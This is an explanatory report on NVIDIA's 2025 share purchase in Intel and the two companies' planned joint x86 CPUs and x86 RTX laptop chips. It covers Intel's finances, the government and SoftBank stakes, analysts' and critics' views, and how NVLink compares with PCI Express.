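# NVIDIA's $5 billion investment in Intel and the agreement to develop chips together

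## What NVIDIA and Intel agreed, and Intel's position at the time

On September 18, 2025, NVIDIA and Intel announced that NVIDIA would buy $5 billion of new Intel stock and that the two companies would develop processors together for data centers and personal computers. The share purchase closed on December 26, 2025 and gave NVIDIA about 4.3% of Intel. The companies set the price and number of shares from the start, but they announced the chip plan without dates or quantities.

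Intel mainly makes CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run operating systems and ordinary programs. NVIDIA mainly makes GPUs, which perform many calculations in parallel and do most AI calculation. An AI server needs both because a "host" CPU prepares the work and passes data to the GPUs. NVIDIA already used Intel CPUs as hosts. In its second-quarter results in July, Intel (2025) listed one of its Xeon 6 server CPUs as the host processor in the DGX B300, then NVIDIA's latest AI system.

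Intel's CPUs use the x86 instruction set, the basic machine language that the processor runs. Most PC and server software targets x86, and Intel's only large competitor in x86 chips is AMD. The main rival instruction set is Arm, which the company Arm licenses to chip designers. Apple and Qualcomm use it in PC processors, and NVIDIA uses it in its Grace and Vera server CPUs. So NVIDIA already had its own CPUs when it signed with Intel, but none of them used x86.

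NVIDIA designs chips and pays other companies, mainly TSMC of Taiwan, to make them. TSMC is a foundry, a business that manufactures chips designed by other companies. Intel runs its own factories and for a few years has been trying to turn them into a foundry too. It offers outside customers both chip manufacturing and advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon closely together into one working unit.

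### Intel in mid-2025

Intel lost $2.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025 on revenue of $12.9 billion. Restructuring charges, largely for layoffs, came to $1.9 billion. Intel lost $18.8 billion in all of 2024, according to its 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*), but $9.9 billion of that was a non-cash charge for future tax deductions it no longer expected to be able to use.

In 2024 the Intel divisions that design and sell processors earned an operating profit of $13.0 billion, while the foundry, which runs Intel's factories, lost $13.3 billion. The exact split depends on the prices that Intel's own divisions pay the foundry, because they are nearly its only customers. Outside customers supplied $159 million of the foundry's $17.3 billion in revenue that year, or less than 1%. In 2025 the foundry's loss narrowed to $10.3 billion and outside revenue rose to $307 million, still under 2% of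 the foundry's total.

Building factories had also drained Intel's cash. Its capital spending, net of government incentives and partners' contributions, was $23.2 billion in 2023 and $10.5 billion in 2024, and in both years it spent more than its operations brought in. On June 28, 2025, it had about $51 billion of debt and $21 billion of cash and short-term investments. In August, a major rating agency cut Intel's credit rating from BBB+ to BBB, citing, among other things, the risks in Intel's foundry strategy.

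Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive in March 2025, responded by cutting spending and staff. Intel dropped planned plants in Germany and Poland, slowed construction of a large site in Ohio and set gross capital spending for 2025 at $18 billion. It planned to end the year with about 75,000 core employees, down from roughly 99,500 at the end of 2024, according to CRN's *Intel's Earnings Bombshell*. Tan told investors that the capacity investments of the previous four years had been "unwise and excessive".

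Intel had little that could compete with NVIDIA's AI chips. Its accelerator, Gaudi, sold so far below plan that Intel took $922 million of inventory-related charges on it in 2024. The AI boom also hurt Intel's older CPU business. Intel acknowledged that customers put GPU systems first, "often at the expense of CPU investment", and said NVIDIA's systems were in highest demand. Intel's data-center revenue grew by less than 1% in 2024.

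The hardest problem was finding outside customers for the foundry. Intel's newest manufacturing process, Intel 18A, was just entering production, and its successor, Intel 14A, was in development. In its quarterly filing of July 2025, quoted by CRN, Intel said it had been "unsuccessful to date in securing any significant external foundry customers". It had earlier announced Amazon Web Services and Microsoft as 18A customers, but evidently did not count them as significant. Intel also warned that it might pause or abandon 14A and later processes if no large customer signed up.

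The reason was cost. Intel's leadership believed it could earn a reasonable return on processes up to and including 18A by making only its own products. For 14A it also needed "a meaningful external customer", as quoted in Futurum Group's *Intel Q2 FY 2025 Results Beat on Revenue*. Without one, Intel expected to move its most advanced products to outside foundries over time, particularly TSMC. An order from NVIDIA would have gone a long way towards meeting that need, so it is important to establish whether the September agreement included one.

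(Intel's sales have recovered since then: Intel (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $16.1 billion, up 25% on a year earlier.)

### The government's stake and SoftBank's

NVIDIA was the third large investor to agree to buy Intel stock within a month. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, was the first. On August 18, 2025, Intel (2025) announced that SoftBank would invest $2 billion at $23 per share. *SoftBank makes $2B investment in Intel* (Korosec, 2025) reported that Intel's stock had closed at $23.66 that day. SoftBank's price was 2.8% lower. The sale of 86,956,522 shares closed on September 26. SoftBank also owns a majority of Arm, whose chip architecture is the main rival to x86, and Intel depends on x86 more than any other company does.

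Four days later, on August 22, Intel and the Commerce Department agreed that the US government would take 433.3 million shares for $8.9 billion. The agreement followed what Fortune (2025) called "a whirlwind of corporate and political drama", in which President Trump demanded Tan's resignation and then reversed course.

The government funded its stake in Intel almost entirely with money it had already committed. According to Intel's release on the agreement with the government, $5.7 billion would come from grants that the Commerce Department had awarded but not yet paid under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes chip manufacturing in the United States. Another $3.2 billion would come from Secure Enclave, a program for making trusted chips for the Defense Department. Intel also quotes a total of $11.1 billion, which includes $2.2 billion in grants it had already received.

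So Intel handed over shares for money that the government had already promised it. It did get something in return, because the promise had come with conditions. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing (a Form 8-K is the notice a US listed company files after a major event) sets out what changed on August 27, 2025:

- The Commerce Department dropped the project milestones that Intel would have had to meet before each payment, along with its claim to a share of the projects' cash flow above set thresholds. It also dropped workforce requirements beyond those in law.
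- Intel still may not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks. Limits remain on expanding chip capacity in certain foreign countries, on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities, and on a change of control involving prohibited buyers.

Intel received the whole $5.7 billion that day. The government pays the Secure Enclave money only as Intel does the work, and the matching 158.7 million shares are held in escrow until Intel does it. If the government never pays some of that money, it still receives half of the shares left in escrow at no charge, and Intel cancels the other half.

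The government paid $20.74 a share for the stock it received immediately and pays $20.00 a share for the stock in escrow, an average of $20.47, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the agreement. Intel described this as a discount to the market price and warned its other stockholders that issuing the shares would dilute their holdings.

The US government's 433,323,000 shares come to 9.0% of Intel when the total includes them, rather than the 9.9% usually reported. Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) gives the 9.9% as a share of Intel's fully diluted stock, which includes shares still to be issued. But 433,323,000 is exactly 9.9% of the 4,377 million shares Intel had on June 28, 2025, before the government's shares existed. Intel's *Note 5* to its annual accounts records that Intel had released only about 3 million shares from escrow by the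 end of 2025, so the government then owned about 278 million shares outright, or 5.6% of the 4,995 million outstanding on January 16, 2026.

The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. It must vote its shares for the board's nominees and follow the board's recommendations on other matters. Intel lists three fairly broad exceptions: the government may vote freely on anything that would breach the agreement, anything that would hamper Intel's ability to carry it out, and any attempt to end or materially damage Intel's relationship with the US government. The government could not sell its shares during the first year, and after that it may sell them only through broadly syndicated offerings.

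The government also received warrants, which are rights to buy more stock at a fixed price. They cover 240.5 million shares at $20 each and last five years, but the government can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. The warrants don't forbid a sale of the foundry, but they could make one expensive for Intel's other stockholders. At Intel's closing price of $24.90 on September 17, 2025, for example, the government could have bought the shares for about $1.2 billion less than their market value. That discount grows as the share price rises. Intel does not expect the warrants to become exercisable.

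Intel disclosed, among other risks, that a large government holding might discourage other companies from making strategic deals with it. NVIDIA signed 24 days after the government did. The government's stake evidently did not deter NVIDIA, though the timing doesn't show that the stake attracted it.

### NVIDIA's share purchase

NVIDIA and Intel signed their agreement on September 15, 2025, three days before they announced it. NVIDIA agreed to buy 214,776,632 new Intel shares for $23.28 each in cash, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025). The total is $4,999,999,992.96, so the companies evidently settled on $5 billion and a share price, then rounded the number of shares down.

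The sale was a private placement, in which a company sells new shares directly to a chosen investor. The money therefore went to Intel, whereas it would have gone to other stockholders if NVIDIA had bought the shares on the stock market.

NVIDIA's purchase gave it no governance or information rights beyond those of any other Intel shareholder, so it did not get a board seat or a veto. Intel's account of the terms also includes no duty to vote with the board like the one the government accepted. If NVIDIA has special influence over Intel, it comes from being a customer and partner, since 4.3% of the vote gives it little power by itself.

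Press accounts disagree on whether NVIDIA bought at a premium or a discount. Intel closed at $24.90 on September 17, the last trading day before the announcement, according to iTiger's *Intel Surges 24%. Nvidia Bets Big on Intel with $5 Billion Stake*. NVIDIA's price was $1.62 below that, a discount of 6.5%, worth about $348 million over the whole purchase. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia finalizes $5B purchase of Intel shares* (2025) puts the discount at 5%, which would require a close of about $24.51. The companies had fixed the price two days before the September 17 close, so the 6.5% includes any change in Intel's stock price in between. NVIDIA paid a premium only relative to the earlier investors, at 13.7% more per share than the government's average and 1.2% more than SoftBank.

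| Buyer | Agreement announced | Closed | Shares | Price per share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | August 18, 2025 | September 26, 2025 | 86,956,522 | $23.00 | $2.0 billion |
| US government | August 22, 2025 | August 27, 2025 | 433,323,000 (158,740,000 of them in escrow) | $20.47 on average | $8.9 billion |
| NVIDIA | September 18, 2025 | December 26, 2025 | 214,776,632 | $23.28 | $5.0 billion |

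The government's low price is not directly comparable with the prices that SoftBank and NVIDIA paid in new cash. The government paid with grants that it already owed Intel on certain conditions, and it also received the warrants.

NVIDIA could not complete the purchase at once because the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a US antitrust law, requires companies to notify the authorities of large acquisitions and wait before closing them. The antitrust agencies cleared the investment in December, according to a Federal Trade Commission notice cited in Reuters' *Nvidia takes $5 billion stake in Intel under September agreement* (2025). Intel issued the shares on December 26, with the number and price unchanged, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing. Intel's stock had risen since the agreement, and when the company disclosed the closing on December 29, the shares traded more than 50% above the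 price NVIDIA paid, according to SiliconANGLE.

NVIDIA's percentage should be based on Intel's share count after the new shares were issued. The 214.8 million shares NVIDIA bought were 4.3% of the 4,995 million outstanding on January 16, 2026. Excluding NVIDIA's shares from the total gives 4.5%, and SiliconANGLE reported 4.4%. The January count must exclude nearly all the government's escrowed shares, because the June 2025 total plus all three investors' shares would exceed 5,100 million. If Intel eventually releases all the escrowed shares, NVIDIA's purchase would fall to about 4.2% of the company, other things equal.

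### What the companies promised to build

In a joint press release on September 18, NVIDIA and Intel (2025) said they would develop "multiple generations" of two kinds of product. Both would connect Intel's processors to NVIDIA's through NVLink, NVIDIA's proprietary high-speed link between chips.

The first product is a custom x86 CPU for data centers. Intel will build it to NVIDIA's requirements, and NVIDIA, as the customer, will put it into its own AI systems and offer it to the market. The second is a PC chip called the x86 RTX SoC, or system-on-chip, which combines the main parts of a computer in one package. It will pair Intel's CPU cores with an NVIDIA RTX graphics chiplet, a small piece of silicon packaged with others to work as one chip. Intel will sell the combined product.

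The release gives no launch dates, volumes, prices or minimum purchases for either product, so outsiders could not use it to estimate how much revenue Intel might expect. Neither company promised exclusivity, so under the published terms NVIDIA can keep developing Arm CPUs and using other suppliers, and Intel can keep developing its own GPUs. Nothing the companies published made the share purchase depend on the chips. Intel disclosed only customary closing conditions, such as antitrust approval, and received the $5 billion before either product existed.

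The release does not commit NVIDIA to having Intel manufacture its own chips, which is the largest omission for Intel's foundry business. Under the release, Intel is to design and manufacture the x86 CPUs, which would bring work to its factories, but those are Intel products. The release does not even specify who will make NVIDIA's RTX GPU chiplet for the PC chip. The closest it comes to a foundry promise is Tan's remark that Intel's process technology, manufacturing and advanced packaging "will complement" NVIDIA's strengths. iTiger said only that NVIDIA "could one day" move its flagship processors from TSMC to Intel. By late December, the press was reporting that NVIDIA had tested Intel's 18A process for its GPUs and stopped.

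In the legal notice at the end of the release, Intel warns of uncertainty over the timing and success of "any products that may be developed through the collaboration". Companies routinely attach such language to announcements, so it is weak evidence of private doubts, but it is consistent with the agreement's public terms, which don't oblige either company to deliver a particular chip by a particular date.

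## How the companies, analysts and critics read the deal

Intel's shares closed at $30.57 on September 18, 2025, up 22.8% from $24.90 the day before. It was their best day since October 1987, according to Oninvest's *Intel stock got a downgrade from Citi*. NVIDIA's shares rose 3.5%, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Buys $5 Billion Stake in Intel, Unveils Joint x86–RTX Chip Roadmap*, and AMD's slipped slightly. Intel's gain added about $26 billion to its market value, roughly five times what NVIDIA had agreed to invest. NVIDIA was paying less than the market price, so the cash alone can't explain the rise. Investors evidently expected the partnership to lead to something larger, and analysts spent the next few days arguing about whether it would.

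### What Huang and Tan said

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and Lip-Bu Tan explained the deal in a joint webcast that afternoon. Huang mainly argued that the custom x86 CPU would let NVIDIA sell its largest AI systems to customers who wanted x86, which he said most of the world's enterprises still ran on. Those systems used a design called NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs and their host CPUs through NVLink so that they work as one machine. NVIDIA offered this design only with its own Arm CPUs. Customers who wanted x86 were limited to PCI Express or to NVLink groups of eight GPUs, according to *NVIDIA becomes major Intel CPU buyer in $5B collaboration* (Buntz, 2025).

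The argument for the x86 RTX SoC was similar. NVIDIA sold separate graphics chips for gaming laptops and mobile workstations, but most other laptops used graphics integrated with the CPU. Huang called that segment "largely unaddressed by Nvidia today", as quoted in CRN Asia's *Intel-Nvidia deal will create ‘new class of integrated graphics laptops,’ Huang says*. Under the plan, NVIDIA would become a large buyer of Intel's server CPUs and a large supplier of graphics chiplets for Intel's PC chips. Tan argued more simply that the companies complemented each other, because NVIDIA led in AI computing and Intel led in CPUs.

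Huang put the opportunity at "$25 to $50 billion" a year. He based this on the data-center CPU market, which he estimated at about $25 billion a year, and the 150 million laptops sold annually. He gave no dollar figure for the laptops. If they account for the other $25 billion, that is about $167 for every laptop sold worldwide, including those that would never contain a joint chip. Huang's range is therefore the total size of the markets the chips would enter, not a forecast of what either company would earn.

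Buntz thought even the $25 billion ambitious, because Precedence Research estimated the entire data-center CPU market at $14 billion in 2025. Huang's figure has held up better than that estimate. In May 2026 NVIDIA expected $20 billion of sales in its current fiscal year from its Grace and Vera CPUs alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia poised to capture two-thirds of the x86 server CPU market*. By then Huang was claiming a $200 billion market for Vera, as Pulse 2.0's *Nvidia* reported. But Grace and Vera are Arm chips that NVIDIA designs itself, so their growth isn't evidence that the partnership with Intel has much to gain.

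When a reporter asked why NVIDIA needed to buy stock as well, Huang answered that it was "going to be such an incredible investment". He said that if NVIDIA was excited about the products, it should also be excited about Intel's prospects. He gave a reason to think the shares were cheap, but didn't explain why a chip partnership required buying them.

Huang and Tan both avoided committing to Intel's foundry. Huang said NVIDIA had always evaluated Intel's manufacturing technology and would continue to, but that the announcement was about products. He praised Foveros, Intel's advanced packaging technology for stacking chiplets, as a way to join the two companies' silicon in the laptop chip. CRN Asia reported that the companies planned to use it. Hollister (2025), in *Nvidia and Intel’s $5 billion deal is apparently about eating AMD’s lunch*, took Huang's remark as a suggestion, since Tan would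 only say that they would "explore the collaboration opportunity".

### The case that Intel had gained

Daniel Ives of Wedbush Securities wrote that the deal brought Intel "front and center into the AI game", as quoted in Value the Markets' *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in struggling rival Intel*. Reuters' *Nvidia's $5 Billion Investment in Intel Inspires Optimism* (2025) quotes Emarketer analyst Gadjo Sevilla, who called the deal "a massive game changer" that turned an AI laggard into "a cog in future AI infrastructure". In the same article, Robert Pavlik of Dakota Wealth thought NVIDIA's name would lend credibility to a company that investors had doubted for some time.

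The most specific argument came from a semiconductor analyst who writes on Substack as Alex_Intel, in *The Intel-Nvidia Alliance*. Intel sold host CPUs for NVIDIA's eight-GPU systems, but it had begun to lose that business as customers moved to 72-GPU systems with Arm hosts. The custom x86 CPU gives Intel a way to keep some of those sales. This is a good reason to think the deal helped Intel, though mostly by protecting sales it already had.

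Some other claims went too far. Sevilla said the investment "ensures Intel's short-term survival", but Intel already had about $21 billion of cash and short-term investments in June. Alex_Intel counted another $16.4 billion that Intel would receive before 2028 from the government, SoftBank and sales of businesses. In *Nvidia Will Contribute $5 Billion to Intel to Build Custom x86 Chips* (Crouse, 2025), David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said NVIDIA had gained "priority access to Intel's foundry capacity" and influence over Intel's roadmap, but the published terms include neither. Bader made a stronger point that Intel was the only credible American alternative if NVIDIA wanted to depend less on Taiwan, though NVIDIA would have to place orders with Intel's foundry to benefit.

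### The case that little had changed

Five billion dollars is small compared with the cost of leading chip factories. It would have covered less than four months of the gross capital spending Intel had planned for 2025. *Days after Intel CEO meets with Trump* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Craig Barrett, a former Intel chief executive, thought Intel needed roughly $40 billion to be competitive. A lower estimate, in Reuters' *Intel CEO sought help from Nadella and Huang before meeting Trump*, was that Intel needed $20 billion or more just to have a chance of winning foundry customers.

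The day after the announcement, Citi's Christopher Danely cut Intel's rating from Neutral to Sell. He expected the custom x86 CPU to be worth only $1 billion to $2 billion to Intel, or about 3% of its expected 2026 sales, according to *Citi sees little upside for Intel, downgrades stock after Nvidia partnership* (2025). He also expected little from the PC chip, because better graphics wouldn't make Intel's CPU cores better than AMD's. Danely's figure, unlike Huang's, is an estimate of what Intel might sell. That makes it more useful for judging the deal, though he based it on a product with no published specifications or volumes.

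Danely's main objection was to the share price. He thought investors were paying for success in Intel's leading-edge foundry business, which in his view had "minimal chance to succeed". He still raised his target price from $24 to $29, because the stock had already risen so far. Intel's shares fell 3.2% on the day of the downgrade, to $29.58. The downgrade turned out to be a poor stock call. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Trump Personally Brokered the Apple-Intel Deal* (May 2026) described a rise to $125. But it credited that rise to a deal with Apple, so the share price is weak evidence against Danely's estimate for the NVIDIA chips.

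Other analysts focused on the lack of a foundry order. In Axios' *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Intel and co-develop chips* (2025), Angelo Zino of CFRA Research questioned whether a partnership "solely for products" would do much for Intel's data-center business. Morningstar's *Nvidia* called the investment immaterial to NVIDIA and doubted it was large enough to make NVIDIA use Intel's factories, even for the joint chips. In a column excerpted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, Asa Fitch of The Wall Street Journal argued that Intel really needed to separate its chip design from its manufacturing. NVIDIA could then work with Intel's designers and have the chips made wherever it liked. However, such a split could trigger the government's warrants.

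The optimists thought an order might come later. Zino himself thought the deal made NVIDIA more likely to eventually use Intel's foundry, and Fitch said other potential customers might follow NVIDIA and invest too. Chris Caso of Wolfe Research couldn't tell whether the deal was "token cooperation intended for political purposes" or the start of something wider, as quoted by Sun (2025) in *Nvidia CEO Denies Trump Admin.'s Involvement in $5 Billion Investment in Intel*.

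### Was NVIDIA buying goodwill in Washington?

Several analysts saw the investment as at least partly political. Matt Britzman of Hargreaves Lansdown told Reuters that it was "less about money and more about influence" and could help ease restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Russ Mould of AJ Bell said the deal "keeps the Trump presidency sweet". The Economist's *Cognac and chips* (2025) called the stake "a shrewd political move".

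NVIDIA had reason to want the government's favor. In August 2025 it needed licenses to export AI chips to China, and Trump asked for 20% of the proceeds in return. Huang bargained him down to 15%, according to The New York Times' *Trump Has Made Himself Commander in Chief of the Chip Industry*. Later that month the government agreed to become an Intel shareholder, and NVIDIA did the same in September.

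On the day of the announcement, The New York Times reported that the administration had approached NVIDIA in January 2025 and asked it to invest in Intel, citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the conversations. In December 2025 Reuters reported, also citing two unnamed people, that Tan had asked Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to vouch for him before he met Trump on August 11. NVIDIA did not comment on the Reuters story.

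Huang said at the press conference, "The Trump administration had no involvement in this partnership at all." He said he had told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about it only that day and that Lutnick was "very excited", according to CTech's *The Trump Administration had no involvement in this partnership*.

The timing supports Huang's account of the chip partnership. He said the talks had lasted about a year, and The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Sun, reported that the companies were discussing a CPU partnership by the second half of 2024, before Trump returned to office and before Tan ran Intel. But the investment could have had a different origin. Alex_Intel argued that the product partnership came from mutual interest, while the White House wanted the investment.

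Alex_Intel gave two further reasons for thinking so. Intel's finance chief had said a couple of weeks earlier that the company wasn't seeking more stake sales, and NVIDIA had bought no comparable stakes in TSMC or in SK Hynix, another important supplier. Neither reason is very strong, because a company in confidential talks has good reason not to disclose them, and NVIDIA does invest in companies it does business with. The Economist pointed out that NVIDIA owned 6.6% of CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company with which it had just struck a $6.3 billion deal.

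Trump has taken credit for NVIDIA's investment. "Nvidia went in, a lot of smart people went in — they followed us," he said on January 13, 2026, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump's cryptic remark states Apple has invested in Intel*. In that remark he claimed that the government bought first, but not that he asked NVIDIA to buy. According to 24/7 Wall St., Lutnick repeatedly met Huang and other executives to push them towards Intel, but that account retells what a talk-show host said on air. A Commerce Department official told Reuters that Lutnick talks to all parties and that the government's stake gives Intel no "leg up".

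Events in late 2026 show how closely the administration now involves itself with both companies. *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court* (Rosciglione, 2026) reports that a shareholder's lawsuit has revealed new details of how the administration pressed Intel for the government's own stake. *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports Trump's claim that he persuaded the board to bring Huang back. Both reports make it easier to believe that the administration pressured NVIDIA in 2025, but neither is evidence that it did.

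There is decent evidence, though from anonymous sources, that the administration wanted NVIDIA to invest. There is no public evidence that NVIDIA did so because of the request or received anything specific in return. The August export licenses came before the deal. NVIDIA had licenses for its more advanced H200 chips by May 2026, but nothing public connects those licenses to Intel. The government's goodwill was probably part of the appeal, since $5 billion was a small sum for NVIDIA and the government controlled its access to a very large market. It is unknown whether NVIDIA would have bought the shares anyway.

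The government's 433.3 million Intel shares gained about $2.5 billion on paper the day the deal was announced, based on closing prices. The press reported larger gains, $4.4 billion in Axios and "almost $5bn" in The Economist, but these evidently count the whole rise since the government bought its shares at $20.47 each. An AI-generated image that Trump posted, which showed the stake up 50%, seems to do the same. All these figures include shares still in escrow.

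### AMD, Arm and Intel's own graphics chips

AMD competes with Intel in CPUs and with NVIDIA in GPUs, and it is good at putting the two together. Its Strix Halo laptop chip combines a powerful CPU with unusually strong integrated graphics, similar to what NVIDIA and Intel now plan to build. Hollister concluded from the press conference that the two companies intended to "eat AMD's lunch".

The threat to AMD in data centers is less obvious but may matter more. AMD planned to sell its own rack-scale GPU system in 2026. Alex_Intel argued that the system would have appealed to companies whose software runs on x86, because NVIDIA's equivalent would have required them to move to Arm. AMD loses that selling point once NVIDIA's racks include an Intel CPU.

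How much AMD loses from the deal depends on what kind of CPU Intel makes for NVIDIA. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA to Take 5 Billion Stake in Intel* noted that Intel sometimes calls a CPU "custom" when it has only adjusted the power and frequency, which AMD could easily match. An x86 CPU with NVLink built in would be a much bigger problem for AMD, and Huang's description suggested this kind of chip. Morningstar thought AMD had less to lose, because it hadn't expected NVIDIA to give AMD more of its host-CPU business anyway.

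Jason Banta, an AMD vice president, said the company was "very confident in our road map" and pointed to its Strix Halo chip, according to CRN Asia's *AMD executive says road map will remain ‘disruptive’*. But AMD later told investors in a securities filing that the partnership could increase competition and put pressure on AMD's prices, according to TrendForce's *AMD Flags Intel–NVIDIA Deal Risks* (2025). Companies list many risks in such filings, so the warning shows that AMD took the deal seriously but doesn't show that it expected to lose sales.

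Arm risked losing its privileged place in NVIDIA's largest systems, and Britzman thought it was "losing some exclusivity". Huang had already said that NVIDIA was "fully committed to the Arm roadmap". NVIDIA expected $20 billion from its Arm-based Grace and Vera processors in fiscal 2027, which suggests that the commitment was sincere.

The deal may be a bigger threat to Intel's own Arc graphics chips. Tan didn't say during the webcast what would happen to them, or to the AI accelerator Intel was developing for large systems. Intel has said Arc will continue, according to TechSpot. Alex_Intel thought Intel would keep its own graphics in ordinary laptops, where buyers need little performance, and use NVIDIA's in gaming machines. Arc would then survive, but Intel would give up the gaming market, where it might have challenged NVIDIA. Hollister regretted this because it would leave buyers without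 a possible third serious competitor in graphics.

Analysts didn't expect much trouble from antitrust regulators, even though the deal makes it harder for rivals to compete. Gartner's *NVIDIA’s $5B Investment in Intel Increases Competitive Barriers* (2025) described the deal as in line with regulatory expectations. Sevilla thought it would reduce regulatory pressure, because NVIDIA would hardly look like a monopolist while helping a competitor. The US agencies later cleared the share purchase.

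### What later events can test

NVIDIA's motives may stay uncertain, but outsiders can check how two of these disputes turn out. One is whether the joint chips will matter, which depends on whether they reach the market with NVLink built in and sell well beyond Danely's figure of $1 billion to $2 billion a year. The other is whether the deal helps Intel's finances and factories, and in particular whether NVIDIA or companies following it give the foundry substantial work.

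## The planned chips: how they would work and when they are due

Neither chip was on sale in early December 2026. The only known launch date for the x86 RTX SoC, the first quarter of 2028, comes from a leak, and the custom x86 CPU has no known date. Both designs rely on NVLink, so their appeal depends partly on how much NVLink improves on PCI Express, which Intel's server CPUs use to connect to NVIDIA's GPUs today.

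### What a CPU does in an AI server

In an AI server, the CPU loads the model from storage. When someone sends the model a question, the CPU receives it over the network, converts the text into numbers and copies them into a GPU's memory. The CPU then launches the model's calculations on the GPU, which does nearly all the arithmetic. Finally, the CPU collects the answer, turns it back into text and sends it out.

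AI agents give the CPU more to do because they work through tasks in many steps, using tools such as web browsers and databases that run mostly on CPUs. Huang argued in March 2026 that agents need those tools to run much faster than human users do, according to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of his keynote at GTC, the company's main conference. Tan told investors in April that customers were installing more server CPUs per AI accelerator than before, according to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) for the first quarter. Both men's companies sell CPUs, so they have an interest in this being true. *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) cites an executive at one of Intel's installation partners who expected autonomous agents to need about one CPU per GPU, though the executive's own business customers weren't building such systems yet.

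The link between CPU and GPU matters most when the GPU runs short of memory. As a model works through a long document, it stores intermediate results that it rereads for every new word. If these outgrow the GPU's memory, which is 288 gigabytes on NVIDIA's Rubin, the server can move some of them to the CPU's memory, which is slower but cheaper to expand. Over PCI Express, software usually has to copy that data back before the GPU can use it. NVIDIA's Grace and Vera CPUs use a version of NVLink that lets the GPU read the CPU's memory directly, almost as an extension of its own.

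The links between GPUs matter too, because the largest models don't fit on one GPU. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so holding it takes at least four Rubin GPUs. Eight of these GPUs have about 2,300 gigabytes of memory in total, and 72 have about 20,700. The GPUs constantly exchange partial results as they calculate, so a large group can work as one system only if the links between them are very fast.

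### PCI Express and NVLink compared

PCI Express connects almost everything inside a server, including storage drives and network cards. A GPU normally uses 16 PCI Express lanes to connect to the CPU or a switch. NVLink connects only processors. Each GPU has many NVLink connections and can send data over them to other GPUs, directly or through NVLink switches, without going through the CPU.

Companies usually quote bandwidth as the sum of both directions. Copying 100 gigabytes from a CPU to a GPU uses only one direction, so the times below are based on half the quoted figure. They assume peak speed, so real transfers take somewhat longer.

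| Connection | What it joins | Two-way bandwidth | One-way bandwidth | Time to move 100 GB one way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI Express 5.0, 16 lanes | CPU and GPU | 126 GB/s | 63 GB/s | 1.6 seconds |
| PCI Express 6.0, 16 lanes | CPU and GPU | 242 GB/s | 121 GB/s | 0.83 seconds |
| NVLink-C2C, in NVIDIA's Grace Hopper | CPU and GPU | 900 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 0.22 seconds |
| NVLink 6, in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems | One GPU and the other GPUs | 3,600 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 0.06 seconds |

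Between a CPU and a GPU, the NVLink in Grace Hopper is about seven times as fast as PCI Express 5.0 and less than four times as fast as PCI Express 6.0. NVLink 6 is almost 29 times as fast as PCI Express 5.0, but that comparison is misleading here because the NVLink 6 figure is for traffic among GPUs. Neither company has published the bandwidth of the custom x86 CPU.

The difference matters more when data moves often. An extra 1.4 seconds is negligible for a server that loads a model once and runs it for a week, but repeated delays could slow responses considerably if the server keeps fetching stored results while users wait. Many customers evidently manage with PCI Express, since Intel said in April that its Xeon line was still the most widely deployed host CPU.

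### What the custom x86 CPU would add

NVIDIA built its largest systems around Arm because it could design an Arm CPU itself and put NVLink in it. Neither Intel nor AMD offered an x86 CPU with NVLink. NVIDIA had previously worked with IBM, which built NVLink into its POWER9 processors. Those processors ran two US government supercomputers, Summit and Sierra, from 2018. But POWER isn't x86, so this didn't help customers with x86 software.

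An x86 CPU doesn't by itself limit a system to eight GPUs. In NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers, the GPUs communicate with each other over NVLink, and only their connection to the Intel CPU uses PCI Express. NVIDIA could presumably have built a larger system the same way, but it designed the 72-GPU rack with its own Arm CPUs on the same boards as the GPUs. A custom x86 CPU with NVLink could replace the Arm CPU in that design. Without one, the gap between x86 systems and NVIDIA's largest racks will widen, because NVIDIA plans to connect 144 GPUs over NVLink in a rack called Kyber.

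The benefit to these customers is mostly in the software around the AI model. The model runs on the GPU and is largely unaffected by the choice of CPU. Databases, security software and the tools that agents use run on the CPU, and programs compiled for x86 don't run directly on Arm. Moving them can be easy if a company has the source code and its suppliers already support Arm, but it is much harder with old commercial programs that nobody at the company can recompile. The custom x86 CPU would let such a company use NVIDIA's largest systems without moving its software first.

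NVIDIA would buy the CPUs from Intel and sell the complete systems. Intel would therefore be paid only for the CPUs, while NVIDIA would collect the much larger sum for the GPUs, switches and other parts.

### How special is Intel's access to NVLink?

In 2025, NVIDIA announced NVLink Fusion, a program that lets other companies license NVLink and build it into their own chips. Arm has joined for data-center products, and so has SiFive, which designs processors for a third instruction set, RISC-V. Amazon Web Services plans to use NVLink in Trainium4, its next AI accelerator, even though Trainium competes with NVIDIA's GPUs.

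NVIDIA lets other companies use NVLink too. Arm's participation could matter a good deal, because many companies base their server CPUs on Arm's designs and some of them might add NVLink. None of the three licensees sells x86 CPUs, though. AMD does, but it has little reason to help NVIDIA sell racks that compete with its own.

Intel also has NVIDIA's stated intention to buy the CPU and put it in NVIDIA systems, which a license alone wouldn't provide. That intention is probably worth more to Intel than the technology, even without a minimum order.

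### The state of the custom x86 CPU in late 2026

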